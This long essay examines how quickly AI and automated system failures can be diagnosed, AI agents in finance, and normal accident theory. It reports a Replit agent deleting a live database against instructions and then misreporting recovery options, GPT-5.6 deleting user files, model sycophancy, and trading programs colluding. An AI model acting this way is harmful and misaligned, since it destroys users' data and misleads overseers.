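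OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread to conversations without the Nerdy personality, probably in part because later training reused answers the model had written. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the habit too, so OpenAI had to add an instruction not to mention goblins. The proper repair had to wait for the next model, whereas engineers who know the cause of a failure in written code can often release a repair within hours.

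In July 2026 some users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that records where a user's own files are, and had then mistakenly deleted the user's folder. This happened most often when people gave the tool full access to their computer without the usual protections. Users could prevent the damage by restricting that access, whether or not anyone could explain the model's mistake.

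Some investigations find no main cause. In October 2025 OpenAI assigned a team to investigate complaints about Codex, its coding tool, and OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports only an accumulation of smaller problems. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse, a software bug that made answers switch language in under 0.25 percent of sessions, and the model's tendency to delete and recreate files when an edit failed. The team may have missed something. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* is one developer's own account of a software fault that OpenAI had released on 1 October. The developer reported its cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days later. Faults in written code can also stay hidden for months, so learned weights are not the only reason diagnosis is slow.

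Diagnosis is even harder when several companies' systems fail at the same time, because each company can examine only its own. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026. OpenAI blamed a routing error, but according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, it was unclear from the companies' explanations whether the outages shared a cause.

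### What traders know about their models

The companies in these cases built the systems they were diagnosing, but in finance, the people responsible for a trading model may understand it less well. Borch, who also took part in the study of Tyler Capital, drew on 213 interviews with people involved in automated trading. He compared systems that follow rules written by people with systems that use machine learning to produce their own. He found that with certain forms of machine learning, people lacked insight into how and why the system arrived at its trading rules, and that the resulting risks were greatest when market conditions changed dramatically.

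Borch connects this with a familiar problem in economics: someone who delegates a decision knows less than the person who carries it out. Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a manager can ask a trader what a rule they wrote was for, but there may be nobody to ask about a learned rule. During a sudden fall in prices, staff might not be able to tell whether the model is selling because of a fault or because its strategy calls for it. The interviews date from 2021 or earlier, so they reflect traders' views of machine learning before the recent growth of language models.

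### Undoing a change before explaining it

A slow diagnosis does not have to delay a rollback. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update before it could explain the problem, and Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault in that model. Trained models are easy to roll back in one respect, because a company can store the old weights and load them again.

But staff need to know which change to undo. Once Cloudflare's engineers suspected the file, they quickly restored an old version, and most of the delay came before that. In March and April 2026, Anthropic's three changes affected different users at different times, so complaints looked like a general decline and did not show which changes were responsible. Releasing changes in stages helps because fewer overlap. The old version also has to work under current conditions, which Knight's did not. A fault present since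 training may have no fault-free earlier version, or may already have passed to the next model, as the goblins did.

Rollback also takes time. OpenAI needed about a day because it wanted to keep ChatGPT stable while switching versions. That was acceptable for a chatbot, but a trading program can't keep running for a day while its owners restore an older version, so it also needs a safe state.

### Can AI tools shorten diagnosis?

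AI already helps with some investigations. OpenAI found the goblin reward by using Codex to compare training outputs. Anthropic tested whether its models could have found the Claude Code memory bug during review. Claude Opus 4.7 found it when given all the relevant code, and the earlier Opus 4.6 did not. But staff already knew the code contained a bug, which makes the test easier than reviewing changes that are mostly sound.

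Companies that run large online services also use AI agents to investigate failures. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a system called XiHe assisted with over 3,000 incidents in 12 months and cut the time needed to find the root cause by 25.8 percent. A saving of that size would have reduced Cloudflare's search from 129 minutes to about 96. The review warns that every such report from real operations comes from the company that built the agent and that nobody has independently replicated the results.

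Researchers have tested agents by planting known faults in online services or replaying recorded ones. Scores vary, partly because the tests differ.

| Test | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) | Whether a model names the right cause, across 754 cases | At best 78 percent on one service and 68 percent on another |
| *SREGym* (2026) | Whether an agent diagnoses and repairs a fault | 38.1 to 72.6 percent diagnosed, 40.4 to 78.5 percent repaired |
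| *SRE-Marathon* (2026) | Handling a continuous stream of overlapping faults | At best 41.3 points out of 100 |

A model can name the right cause of a failure partly by luck. In about 30 percent of cases in *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 named the correct cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models solve well under half the cases in another test, OpenRCA, which grades only the final answer. Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks the steps that lead to the answer, and that check showed that a large share of the correct answers were not grounded in the evidence. An operator deciding whether to shut down a service can't easily tell a lucky guess from a sound diagnosis.

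Agents score lower under the conditions that matter most in a fast failure. *SREGym* added unrelated disturbances, and every combination of agent and model diagnosed fewer faults. In *SRE-Marathon*, agents often located the fault but seldom repaired it in time as the workload grew. Earlier tests may have been too easy, since *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) criticizes them for typically using toy software.

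Disturbances reduced the agents' success at repair less than their success at diagnosis. Stratus, one of the agents in *SREGym*, can undo a failed repair and try again, and it achieved the highest repair rate when it used a suitable model. Such an agent can succeed without correctly explaining the failure, as long as its mistakes can be undone. That is usually true of restarting a web server but not of a completed share trade, which is binding.

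These tests cover faults in cloud services' software and settings, so they don't show how well AI could explain a fault in a model's weights. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, is the most direct approach to that problem. The companies don't describe using it in their investigations. Staff instead compared versions, outputs, settings and reward scores, and found the goblin reward without explaining any individual weight.

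### Diagnosis time and propagation time

The table sets the time people had in this and earlier cases against the time they took to find a cause.

| Case | Time before serious harm | Time to find the cause | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 2 to 3 minutes for the steam generators to boil dry | 8 minutes to find the closed valves | Equipment and maintenance |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | 1 hour 52 minutes from the alarm failure to the final cascade | Over 90 minutes to suspect the alarms | Written code, trees and overloaded lines |
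| Knight Capital, 2012 | About 1 second to pass its own limit | Not found while the faulty trading continued | Written code and its installation |
| Sterling, 2016 | 38 seconds to the lowest price | No precise answer after more than a year | Several likely causes |
| UK air traffic, 2023 | 4 hours of stored data, useful for about 2 | About 4 and a half hours | Written code |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 84 seconds | Almost 11 months | Voltage control and relay settings |
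| GPT-4o sycophancy, 2025 | No fixed deadline | Still provisional after 8 days | The model's training |
| Claude's worse answers, 2025 | No fixed deadline | 38 days for all three faults | Software around the model |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | None, as errors reached customers at once | A little over 2 hours | The file supplied to a learned model |
| ChatGPT's goblins, 2025–26 | No serious harm | About 4 months | The model's training |

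The comparison overstates how long diagnosis takes. The 11 months in Spain and the year in Britain were spent on public investigations, which aim for a full explanation. Operators need only enough understanding to choose a remedy, and Knight's staff could have disconnected their program without knowing why it was failing. The long times at AI companies also include weeks when nobody was looking for the cause. OpenAI didn't treat the goblins as urgent, whereas diagnosis took Cloudflare hours when traffic was failing around the world.

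The sample is also skewed towards failures that someone eventually explained. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected public incident reports from large cloud services for *CloudIR-Bench* and found that in many of them the company wrote only that it had resolved the problem, without giving a cause. They left out three companies whose reports mostly lacked enough detail. Companies also choose which failures to describe and have an interest in protecting their reputations.

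None of the AI faults in the table occurred in finance, power grids or logistics, so their diagnosis times may not apply to those fields. A model that controls one narrow process might be easier to examine than a chatbot that millions of people use in different ways. But Borch's traders may know less about their models than OpenAI knows about its own.

In the fastest systems, finding the cause takes far longer than the failure itself, even with generous allowances. Cloudflare's search took about 90 times as long as the collapse of the Spanish grid, so a tool that saved a quarter of that time would barely help. People are more likely to find the cause in time where they keep stock or can work by hand. Hospitals with 48 hours of insulin could wait for an explanation that took as long as Cloudflare's, but not for one that took eight days.

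## Does adding AI make finance, grids and logistics more tightly coupled?

AI could give people more or less time to find a fault. Automating steps that used to wait for a person removes delays in which someone might have noticed a mistake, but detecting trouble earlier or finding another route for a delivery adds time. The evidence is strongest for finance, where researchers have surveyed firms, built formal models and run simulations.

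### How often AI acts without approval

An AI system that drafts a research note leaves the decision to the reader, while one that places an order acts before anyone checks it. Surveys of AI use often don't distinguish between the two. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the FCA, found that 75 percent of firms used AI. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the survey also found that about 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making. In roughly a quarter of these, the AI made a range of decisions alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2 percent of uses were fully autonomous, and most models did work where a mistake would have a small impact.

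AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, have spread since then. The two regulators' 2026 survey covers them, but the law firm Burges Salmon (2026) expected results only by the end of the year. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 52 percent of financial firms were adopting agents, 29 percent in pilots and 23 percent at a more advanced stage. Of the 352 firms, 203 were fintechs, young companies built around technology. Fintechs were more likely to be adopting agents than traditional institutions (57 against 45 percent), so a sample with more banks would have given a lower figure. The most common uses of AI overall were internal, such as automating office processes and writing software.

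Adoption rates are also a poor measure of how much authority AI agents have. CIO Dive (2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance finding that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those gave them autonomy. An autonomous agent might sort emails or move money, but only moving money shortens the time before a mistake does harm. In her June speech, Breeden said that shopping agents had mostly recommended purchases and left people to complete them.

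Share trading is different because automation there is much older. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that machine-learning algorithms account for 60 to 70 percent of share trading by volume in the United States and other major markets. These programs execute trades, but each has a much narrower job than an agent that reads the news and plans a strategy. In lending, AI mostly helps loan officers process information, according to the economist Tobias Adrian's *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026). *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, likewise found banks more cautious about using AI for core decisions involving customers and markets, partly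 because its reasoning is hard to explain.

None of these percentages covers grids or logistics. Grid operators use machine learning mainly to forecast, while the relays that act within a fraction of a second follow fixed settings. In logistics, software has long reordered routine goods without human approval, so a machine-learned forecast can affect a delivery even when no AI agent is involved. How far AI acts alone in these sectors therefore depends more on what the company connects it to than on the model.

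### Lost delays and lost checks

The simplest way for AI to tighten coupling is to act faster. Adrian expects generative AI to speed up the design, testing, launch and withdrawal of trading strategies. He worries that the speed of share and currency markets will spread to assets that trade less often and more slowly. Many of these trades take place privately between dealers, where circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well or not exist, so their slowness has been a kind of unintended safeguard.

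Banks rely on a similar safeguard, which is that most customers leave their money where it is. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) describes a November speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents might move deposits faster than banks could respond. Customers who would never have queued at a branch to withdraw their money might let an agent move it overnight.

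AI can also remove the people between one step and the next. Suppose a freight company forecasts demand, orders goods, books trucks and pays suppliers. A person spends two hours checking the result of each of the first three steps before the next begins, so a bad forecast takes at least six hours to lead to a payment. If each checker catches half the errors that reach them, one in eight gets through. If the company lets AI agents pass their results directly to one another, every error gets through within minutes. But if the checkers were approving almost everything by habit and catching only one error in ten, 73 percent of errors were already getting through. The company then loses less scrutiny by removing them, but it still loses the six hours in which someone else, such as a puzzled truck driver, might have phoned to question the order.

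*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) gives two reasons to expect firms to remove human checks. A firm that keeps people in the process is slower than a rival that doesn't. Firms also extend trust gradually, giving AI simple tasks first and more important ones as it succeeds, until it reaches a task it can't do well. The paper compares this to the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job beyond their ability.

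Checks on AI-written software can weaken while they remain in place. In the Cambridge survey, 42 percent of financial firms had fully deployed AI for writing software, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance concluded that the volume and speed of the resulting code were making manual review increasingly ineffective. The Financial Stability Board's 12 recommended practices are not binding, and firms can choose among them. They include human oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* (2026) interprets this advice as shaped by the limits of what people can review at scale. Automated monitors can keep up with agents, but a monitor built on the same model as an agent may share its blind spots.

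Agents can also become coupled by responding to one another. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash followed a simple rule about volume, and it sped up as other traders passed its contracts around. Learned systems can develop such responses without anyone writing a rule. The Decoder describes simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs learned to behave like a cartel without communicating, and made above-average profits at other traders' expense. Adrian thinks regulators may struggle to see such interactions as they happen. Firms may also respond alike because they depend on the same few suppliers. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of the financial firms used OpenAI's models.

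### A model of faster runs

Danielsson and Uthemann model the concern about speed formally. Each investor decides whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The strength of the financial system is θ (theta), the share of investors who can run before a crisis occurs. An investor who stays pays c and receives b if there is no crisis, for a gain of b − c, but loses c if there is one. An investor who runs gains and loses nothing.

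Whether staying makes sense depends on what everyone else does. In the model's solution, an investor on the borderline between running and staying regards every possible share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis is then θ, and staying is worth bθ − c on average. This equals zero, the payoff from running, at the threshold

θ* = c/b

Investors run when the system's strength is below a threshold, θ*. If staying costs 4 and pays 10, θ* is 0.4, so investors would bring down a system that could have survived a third of them leaving.

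To represent speed, Danielsson and Uthemann assume that people who try to run get out in time only with probability p, while AI investors always do. If a share μ (mu) of investors are AI, the threshold becomes

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The table uses invented values, with c/b at 0.4 and people getting out half the time.

| Share of AI investors | Threshold below which investors run |
|---|---|
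| 0 | 0.20 |
| 25 percent | 0.25 |
| 50 percent | 0.30 |
| 100 percent | 0.40 |

A system that could survive 28 percent of its investors leaving would be safe in the first two rows and fail in the last two, although its finances are the same in every row. Investors who can leave easily have more reason to try, and the other investors know this.

However, the formula does not depend on these investors being intelligent. A phone app that let every customer withdraw at once would raise p and have the same effect. The model therefore supports a claim about fast exits, and AI is one possible cause of them.

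In the model, if AI gives each investor a more accurate private estimate of θ, the threshold doesn't move, but behaviour changes more sharply around it. Fewer investors run from a sound system, and nearly all run from a weak one. If AI instead leads investors to rely on the same public information, that information can coordinate them, and the same facts may lead either everyone to stay or everyone to leave. Danielsson and Uthemann think shared data is likely because many firms buy it from the same vendors and copy the most successful model designs.

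They conclude that a crisis that once took days or weeks could now take minutes or hours. Investors in the model decide only once, so it can't show how long a crisis would take. The estimate rests instead on the speed of AI and on comparisons with events such as the 2010 flash crash. It is plausible for assets that trade electronically, but less so for a crisis that spreads through loans and legal contracts.

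Danielsson and Uthemann also expect AI to make ordinary days calmer by absorbing small shocks, but to make rare crises worse. That could make its failures harder to correct. Firms would gain confidence in AI during the calm years, but every financial crisis differs from the last in its details, so past data would be least useful during the next one. Danielsson and Uthemann call this AI wrong-way risk, because AI would be least reliable when decisions mattered most.

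Among other remedies, they recommend that central banks set up lending facilities that start automatically when prices fall by a set amount. Investors who know this support is available have less reason to run. They also propose direct links between the AI systems of regulators and firms, so that a regulator could quickly ask how firms would react to a measure. These links might give regulators time they now lack, but would also connect systems that can now fail separately.

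### Simulated investors

In a study published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, Anand and colleagues tested how AI investors behave in a simulated run on a simplified mutual fund. Several independent AI investors each decided whether to redeem their shares for a small, certain payment or stay for a larger, uncertain one. The value of staying depended on the state of the economy and on how many others redeemed.

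If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever the investors do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone leaves, so nobody should leave. In between, theory allows either outcome, because it makes sense for each investor to do what the others do.

The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. Q-learning programs learn by trial and error, keeping a running estimate of what each choice pays. They all redeemed, even when the economy was strong. Large language models reason in text from a description of the situation. They never redeemed when the economy was strong, but their decisions became hard to predict when it was in the middle range.

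The Q-learning programs showed what the researchers call the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 2 nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. If a program starts with the correct estimate for staying and moves it halfway toward each new result, a single default lowers the estimate from 1.8 to 0.9. Redeeming now looks better, so the program redeems and, apart from occasional random trials, never stays long enough to correct the estimate. These numbers are invented, but Anand and colleagues describe the same mechanism. No program was faulty or malicious, but the investors ended up worse off than if they had all stayed.

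The language models disagreed for another reason. They were identical and had the same instructions, but nothing in those instructions showed which outcome to expect in the middle range. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy, their expectations converged and they acted alike. The same estimates made no difference to the Q-learning investors.

Anand and colleagues see the models' disagreement as a risk because it makes behaviour hard to predict. Danielsson and Uthemann would see some benefit in it, since investors who hold different views absorb shocks by buying what others sell. A fund with some cash might survive losing an unpredictable half of its investors, but not all of them, so which view is right depends on how much slack the fund has.

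The simulation shows that the choice of learning method can decide whether a run occurs. It can't show how fast a run would unfold in a real market, where trading firms have loss limits and staff who might intervene. The Bank of England is working on a more elaborate version with the Bundesbank and the BIS Innovation Hub, a research centre for central banks. Breeden said they were experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. One project, Logos, observes agents built on language models in a simulated market. The work could also test whether designers can build public aims, such as market stability, into an agent's objectives. There were no results to report when she gave her speech.

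### Agents that damaged live systems

The clearest cases of AI agents doing quick damage come from software development. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Such commands usually finish within seconds, so he had no chance to intervene.

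Lemkin asked the agent about recovering the data and was told that a rollback would not work, but he later found that it did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the agent had deleted the data and called this unacceptable, but pointed out that the company kept backups that let customers restore a whole project with one click. Replit also began to separate the databases that agents use during development from the live ones.

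The harm in this case took seconds, and the repair could have been almost as quick. The agent that had caused the problem delayed the repair by giving a wrong diagnosis, much as gauges misled operators at Three Mile Island. An organisation that relies on the same agent to act, report what it did and advise on recovery has less independent information than one that checks with a person or a separate tool.

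Lemkin's instruction was also only a sentence in a conversation, which the agent could fail to follow. If the agent had lacked permission to change the database, the database would have been safe whether or not the agent followed the instruction. Limited access would also have protected the files GPT-5.6 deleted a year later.

These failures affected individual projects and computers, and the Replit data was recoverable because a copy existed. If an agent made the same kind of mistake with payments or freight, restoring a backup would not undo it. For example, restoring a bank's records does not recover money that a stranger has already withdrawn.

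### How AI could add slack

AI can also give people more time to respond to problems. According to the law firm Linklaters, the Financial Stability Board's June report notes that financial firms use AI to detect cyber threats, find weaknesses in their systems and recover faster from incidents such as ransomware attacks. Adrian says AI can help risk managers spot fraud and see patterns in complicated portfolios that they would otherwise miss. Such tools speed up detection and repair, which gives people a better chance of acting before serious harm occurs if nothing else changes.

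The evidence that AI can give early warning of a financial crisis is weaker. Danielsson and Uthemann cite studies in which machine learning predicted crises more accurately than other methods, but they doubt that this will hold for new kinds of crisis. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-based models identified risks in the ECB's own financial stability reviews more precisely than a method that counts words from a dictionary. The models were reading warnings that ECB staff had already written, so the test shows that AI can help with analysis but not that it can predict a crisis.

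AI could also make markets less tightly coupled if it led traders to use more varied information. The Financial Stability Board reports that large asset managers use machine learning to analyse alternative data, meaning sources other than prices and company accounts. If one fund's model uses data on shipping movements and another's uses card payments, the funds are less likely to sell at the same moment. Whether this outweighs the effect of shared vendors and popular model designs is an empirical question that simulations with identical investors can't settle. The language models in the ECB study never withdrew from a sound fund, which suggests that some AI would be less prone to panic than the older kind.

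In logistics, a system that finds another truck, port or supplier within minutes provides the substitutes that Perrow listed as a mark of loose coupling. On grids, software that found a safe way to shift power after a line failed could give operators more of the time they lacked in 2003. It is reasonable to argue that AI could loosen coupling in both sectors, but this argument concerns what AI could do, whereas the surveys and simulations in finance at least record what firms or programs did.

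The benefit also depends on whether organisations keep the time that AI saves them. Companies commonly hold safety stock in proportion to the usual error in their forecasts. Suppose a hospital uses 100 vials of insulin a day and keeps 200 for expected use between deliveries plus 200 as safety stock. If an AI forecast halves the usual error, the hospital can cut its safety stock to 100 vials without bad forecasts causing shortages more often than before. Managers will see this as a saving with no drawback, which is true on ordinary days.

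But those 100 vials had also protected patients against other disruptions, such as a cyberattack, a closed road, or a fault in the forecasting system itself. When deliveries stop, the hospital now has three days of supply instead of four. If it had kept the old stock and used the better forecast only as an early warning, it would have gained time to respond and kept the fourth day.

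## Does normal accident theory explain these failures?

Managers who cut a hospital's insulin stock after buying a better forecast have chosen to have less slack, and they could choose otherwise. This fits poorly with Perrow's theory, in which accidents follow from a system's own characteristics and trying harder only postpones them. Most of his critics accept that complexity and coupling matter but object to the word "inevitable".

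### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied organisations that do hazardous work and seldom have serious accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the management of electricity grids. They called these high-reliability organisations and credited their safety to the way staff worked. In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld reduced the findings to five practices, which the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, explains in some detail:

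- Staff are preoccupied with failure. They study every near miss, and if nothing goes wrong for a while they suspect that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They are reluctant to simplify, so they bring in people with different training who can interpret the same event in different ways.
- They stay sensitive to operations. A small group always knows the current state of the system and checks whether known inputs explain its behaviour.
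- They are committed to resilience, which means that teams rehearse surprises and practise improvising.
- They defer to expertise. Decisions go to whoever knows most about the problem, and anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

Several of the failures described so far look different when compared with this list. FirstEnergy's operators took a long silence from their alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. Knight's staff had 97 emails about the faulty function but didn't recognize them as warnings. NERL's engineers worked through the escalation steps one at a time while the stored flight data ran out.

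The high-reliability school also answered Perrow's dilemma about authority by arguing that an organisation can switch between central and local control. An aircraft carrier runs on the Navy's chain of command, but even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Min and Borch draw on both schools. They describe automated markets as tightly coupled and complex, but think high-reliability practices can curb some of the risk for a trading firm.

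### Slack behind the good records

The engineer Nancy Leveson and her co-authors argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) that both schools misjudged their examples. In their view, air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers set the separation rules that Perrow also credited, and they divided the airspace into sectors that barely interact. La Porte and his colleagues observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a crew could delay or divert flights if conditions were bad.

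The sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one. Local decisions work on the carrier because there is little other traffic around it, so aborting a landing puts the aircraft in a safe state. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway.

Leveson and colleagues add that studying only organisations with good records can't show that their practices caused those records. The organisations had other advantages. La Porte himself described them as having nearly full technical knowledge and stable processes, and US air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years. Few firms that adopt machine learning have these advantages. Borch's traders did not fully understand their own models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic change their models every few months.

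This criticism partly supports Perrow's theory, since the safest organisations turn out to have the slack he recommended. But people deliberately built that slack into work he thought especially dangerous, which weakens the theory.

Dietterich thinks nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich did not know their procedures, but he could imagine staff at such an event checking every match carefully. An officer whose body camera raises a false alarm during an armed confrontation has no time to do that, even if the software is identical.

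### Sagan and the nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. *Machine Failing* describes an event of this kind, a false alert in 1979. Somebody loaded training data into a missile-warning computer just as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station, and the United States began preparing to retaliate against a nonexistent Soviet attack.

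According to Perrow's entry *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan applied each theory to his cases and found high-reliability theory inadequate. Training was ineffective, and organisations often failed to learn from accidents or learned the wrong thing. Sagan traced this to two features Perrow had underplayed. People in a large organisation can attend to only a fraction of what happens, and groups within it protect their own interests, sometimes at the expense of safety.

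The verdict Perrow reported favoured his own theory. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be read as evidence either that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked. By 2009 there had been no accidental nuclear detonation in more than 60 years, but that record could easily have occurred even if the risk was higher than almost anybody would accept. If the chance of an accidental detonation were 1 percent every year, the chance of 60 years without one would be 0.99^60, or about 55 percent.

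Near misses are common enough for researchers to learn things from them that they can't learn from the absence of accidents. But each near miss includes both a failure and a safeguard that worked, and Sagan's method doesn't settle how to weigh one against the other.

### Can anyone prove the theory wrong?

In *The limits of normal accident theory*, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that the theory covers very few accidents, has ill-defined concepts, and is of little use for policy. He also argues that adding ideas about organisations, interest groups and power, as Sagan did, replaces the theory instead of extending it.

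Perrow largely agrees with Hopkins that system accidents are rare. He did not class Bhopal, Chernobyl or *Challenger* as system accidents, and he counted few even at nuclear plants. Rare accidents can still matter if nobody knows how to stop them. But Hopkins is right that a theory of rare accidents is a poor guide to most of what goes wrong.

The vagueness is harder to excuse, because Perrow listed traits but gave no way to score a system on them. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, he admitted that he might have placed some systems on his chart partly based on a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. If so, we should expect the accidents to match the chart. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity" except for others to test the scheme on new systems with stricter definitions.

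Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records. Commercial flying is very safe, although the chart puts aircraft, like nuclear weapons, in its dangerous corner, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. Mines, refineries and chemical plants have had many accidents, although mining and most manufacturing are far from that corner. Perrow can partly answer this, because his chart puts chemical plants in the dangerous corner, not with manufacturing, and he expected mines to have plenty of accidents of the ordinary kind.

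The reply makes the theory hard to refute. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs safely for 30 years, a defender can say that its accident is still to come. If the plant explodes because managers skipped maintenance, the defender can classify the explosion as a component failure. Even the prediction that an accident will happen "sooner or later" rules out very little, since anything with a constant chance of failing will eventually fail.

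### Measuring refineries and light switches

By 2001 researchers had made very few attempts to test the theory, according to *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001). Frederick Wolf made the most direct one. According to Sammarco's summary in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), Wolf described each refinery as a network of processing units, the pipes between them, and the points where staff monitor and control the flow. He used these to estimate the largest number of states the refinery could be in. For example, ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations, and 20 valves have more than a million, far more than operators could learn.

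Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions. This supports Perrow's theory, but a complexity index built from units and pipes also rises with a refinery's size. Larger refineries have more places to leak, so the index alone can't separate the effect of complexity from that of size.

In *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between the resources available to a refinery and how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. He suggested that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the chemistry. Hospitals that cut their insulin stock would be creating tight coupling in the same way. Because managers choose this kind of coupling, it is hard to call the resulting accidents inevitable.

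Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the US government, tested how complexity affects understanding by having 32 people use simpler and more complex versions of a simulated lighting control system. They found the complex versions less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of his 15 measures of the system's internal structure correlated with their ratings. The experiment involved no accidents and no deadline, so it supports only Perrow's claim that complexity makes a system harder to follow. Together, these studies suggest that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents and confusion, but none of them shows that accidents are inevitable.

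### Accidents as a failure of control

Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow and the high-reliability school both assume that accidents begin with something breaking, and that this is often false. For example, when the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced a signal that the software treated as a sign of landing. The software switched off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, engines and software had all met their specifications.

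In Leveson's method, STAMP, safety means enforcing constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when the people, machines and organisations responsible don't enforce a constraint. To enforce one, a controller needs feedback about the process, a reasonably accurate picture of its current state, and a way to act on the process. FirstEnergy's operators had the power to shed load, but their picture of the grid was more than an hour out of date. Knight had a limit on its 33 Account, but nothing enforced it.

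The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, applies the approach to loss of control over AI. Its checklist for any controller (sensing, understanding, deciding and acting) closely resembles the steps of correction. The essay focuses mostly on AI agents that could interfere with the people overseeing them, but the checklist is just as useful for systems that don't interfere. For example, a regulator with too few analysts fails at the understanding step even if no AI system misleads it.

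STAMP gives engineers practical steps to take, which Hopkins found lacking in Perrow's theory. Leveson's group used it to model NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. In the model, pressure to finish sooner made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because rushed work had to be redone. But STAMP is no easier to refute than Perrow's theory, since investigators can describe almost any accident afterwards as inadequate control. It works better for finding weaknesses than for predicting which systems will fail. It also doesn't solve the problem of speed, because a controller can choose the right constraint and still apply it too late to prevent an accident.

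### Mistakes made before the system was switched on

*Machine Failing* (*Texas National Security Review*, 2024) criticises both schools for looking only at what happens after an organisation starts using a system. It attributes military software accidents to the way armed forces buy software. In the usual sequence, known as the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and its users first try it near the end, when changes are expensive.

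In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The battery's software had a timing error that grew the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. *Machine Failing* concludes that the accident was not "normal", since people understood the cause and had a remedy. A better safety culture in the Army would not have prevented it either, because the gap was between the soldiers and the contractor.

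The argument rests mainly on four cases. One, a relative success, is software that developers revised repeatedly with its users' help and that the US military relied on during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Four cases can't show how often procurement is to blame. But the explanation fits the UK air traffic failure well, because NERL had never known about the check that its supplier left out of the rewritten software. It fits Knight's failure less well, because Knight had changed and installed the faulty software itself.

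### Perrow's verdict on 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 looked like an ideal case for normal accident theory. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argued that an unusual number of mortgage defaults set off complex and tightly coupled interactions that bankers and officials could not control. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Innovating Our Way to a Meltdown* also called the crisis a systems accident, but one that involved interactions among the by-products of financial innovations rather than among failures.

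Perrow disagreed in *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010). He accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled but blamed people at the top of finance who knew the risks and took them anyway. He wrote that complexity and coupling "only made deception easier and the consequences more extensive". Palmer and Maher also saw a role for wrongdoing, so the dispute is largely about whether the structure of the system caused the crisis or enlarged it.

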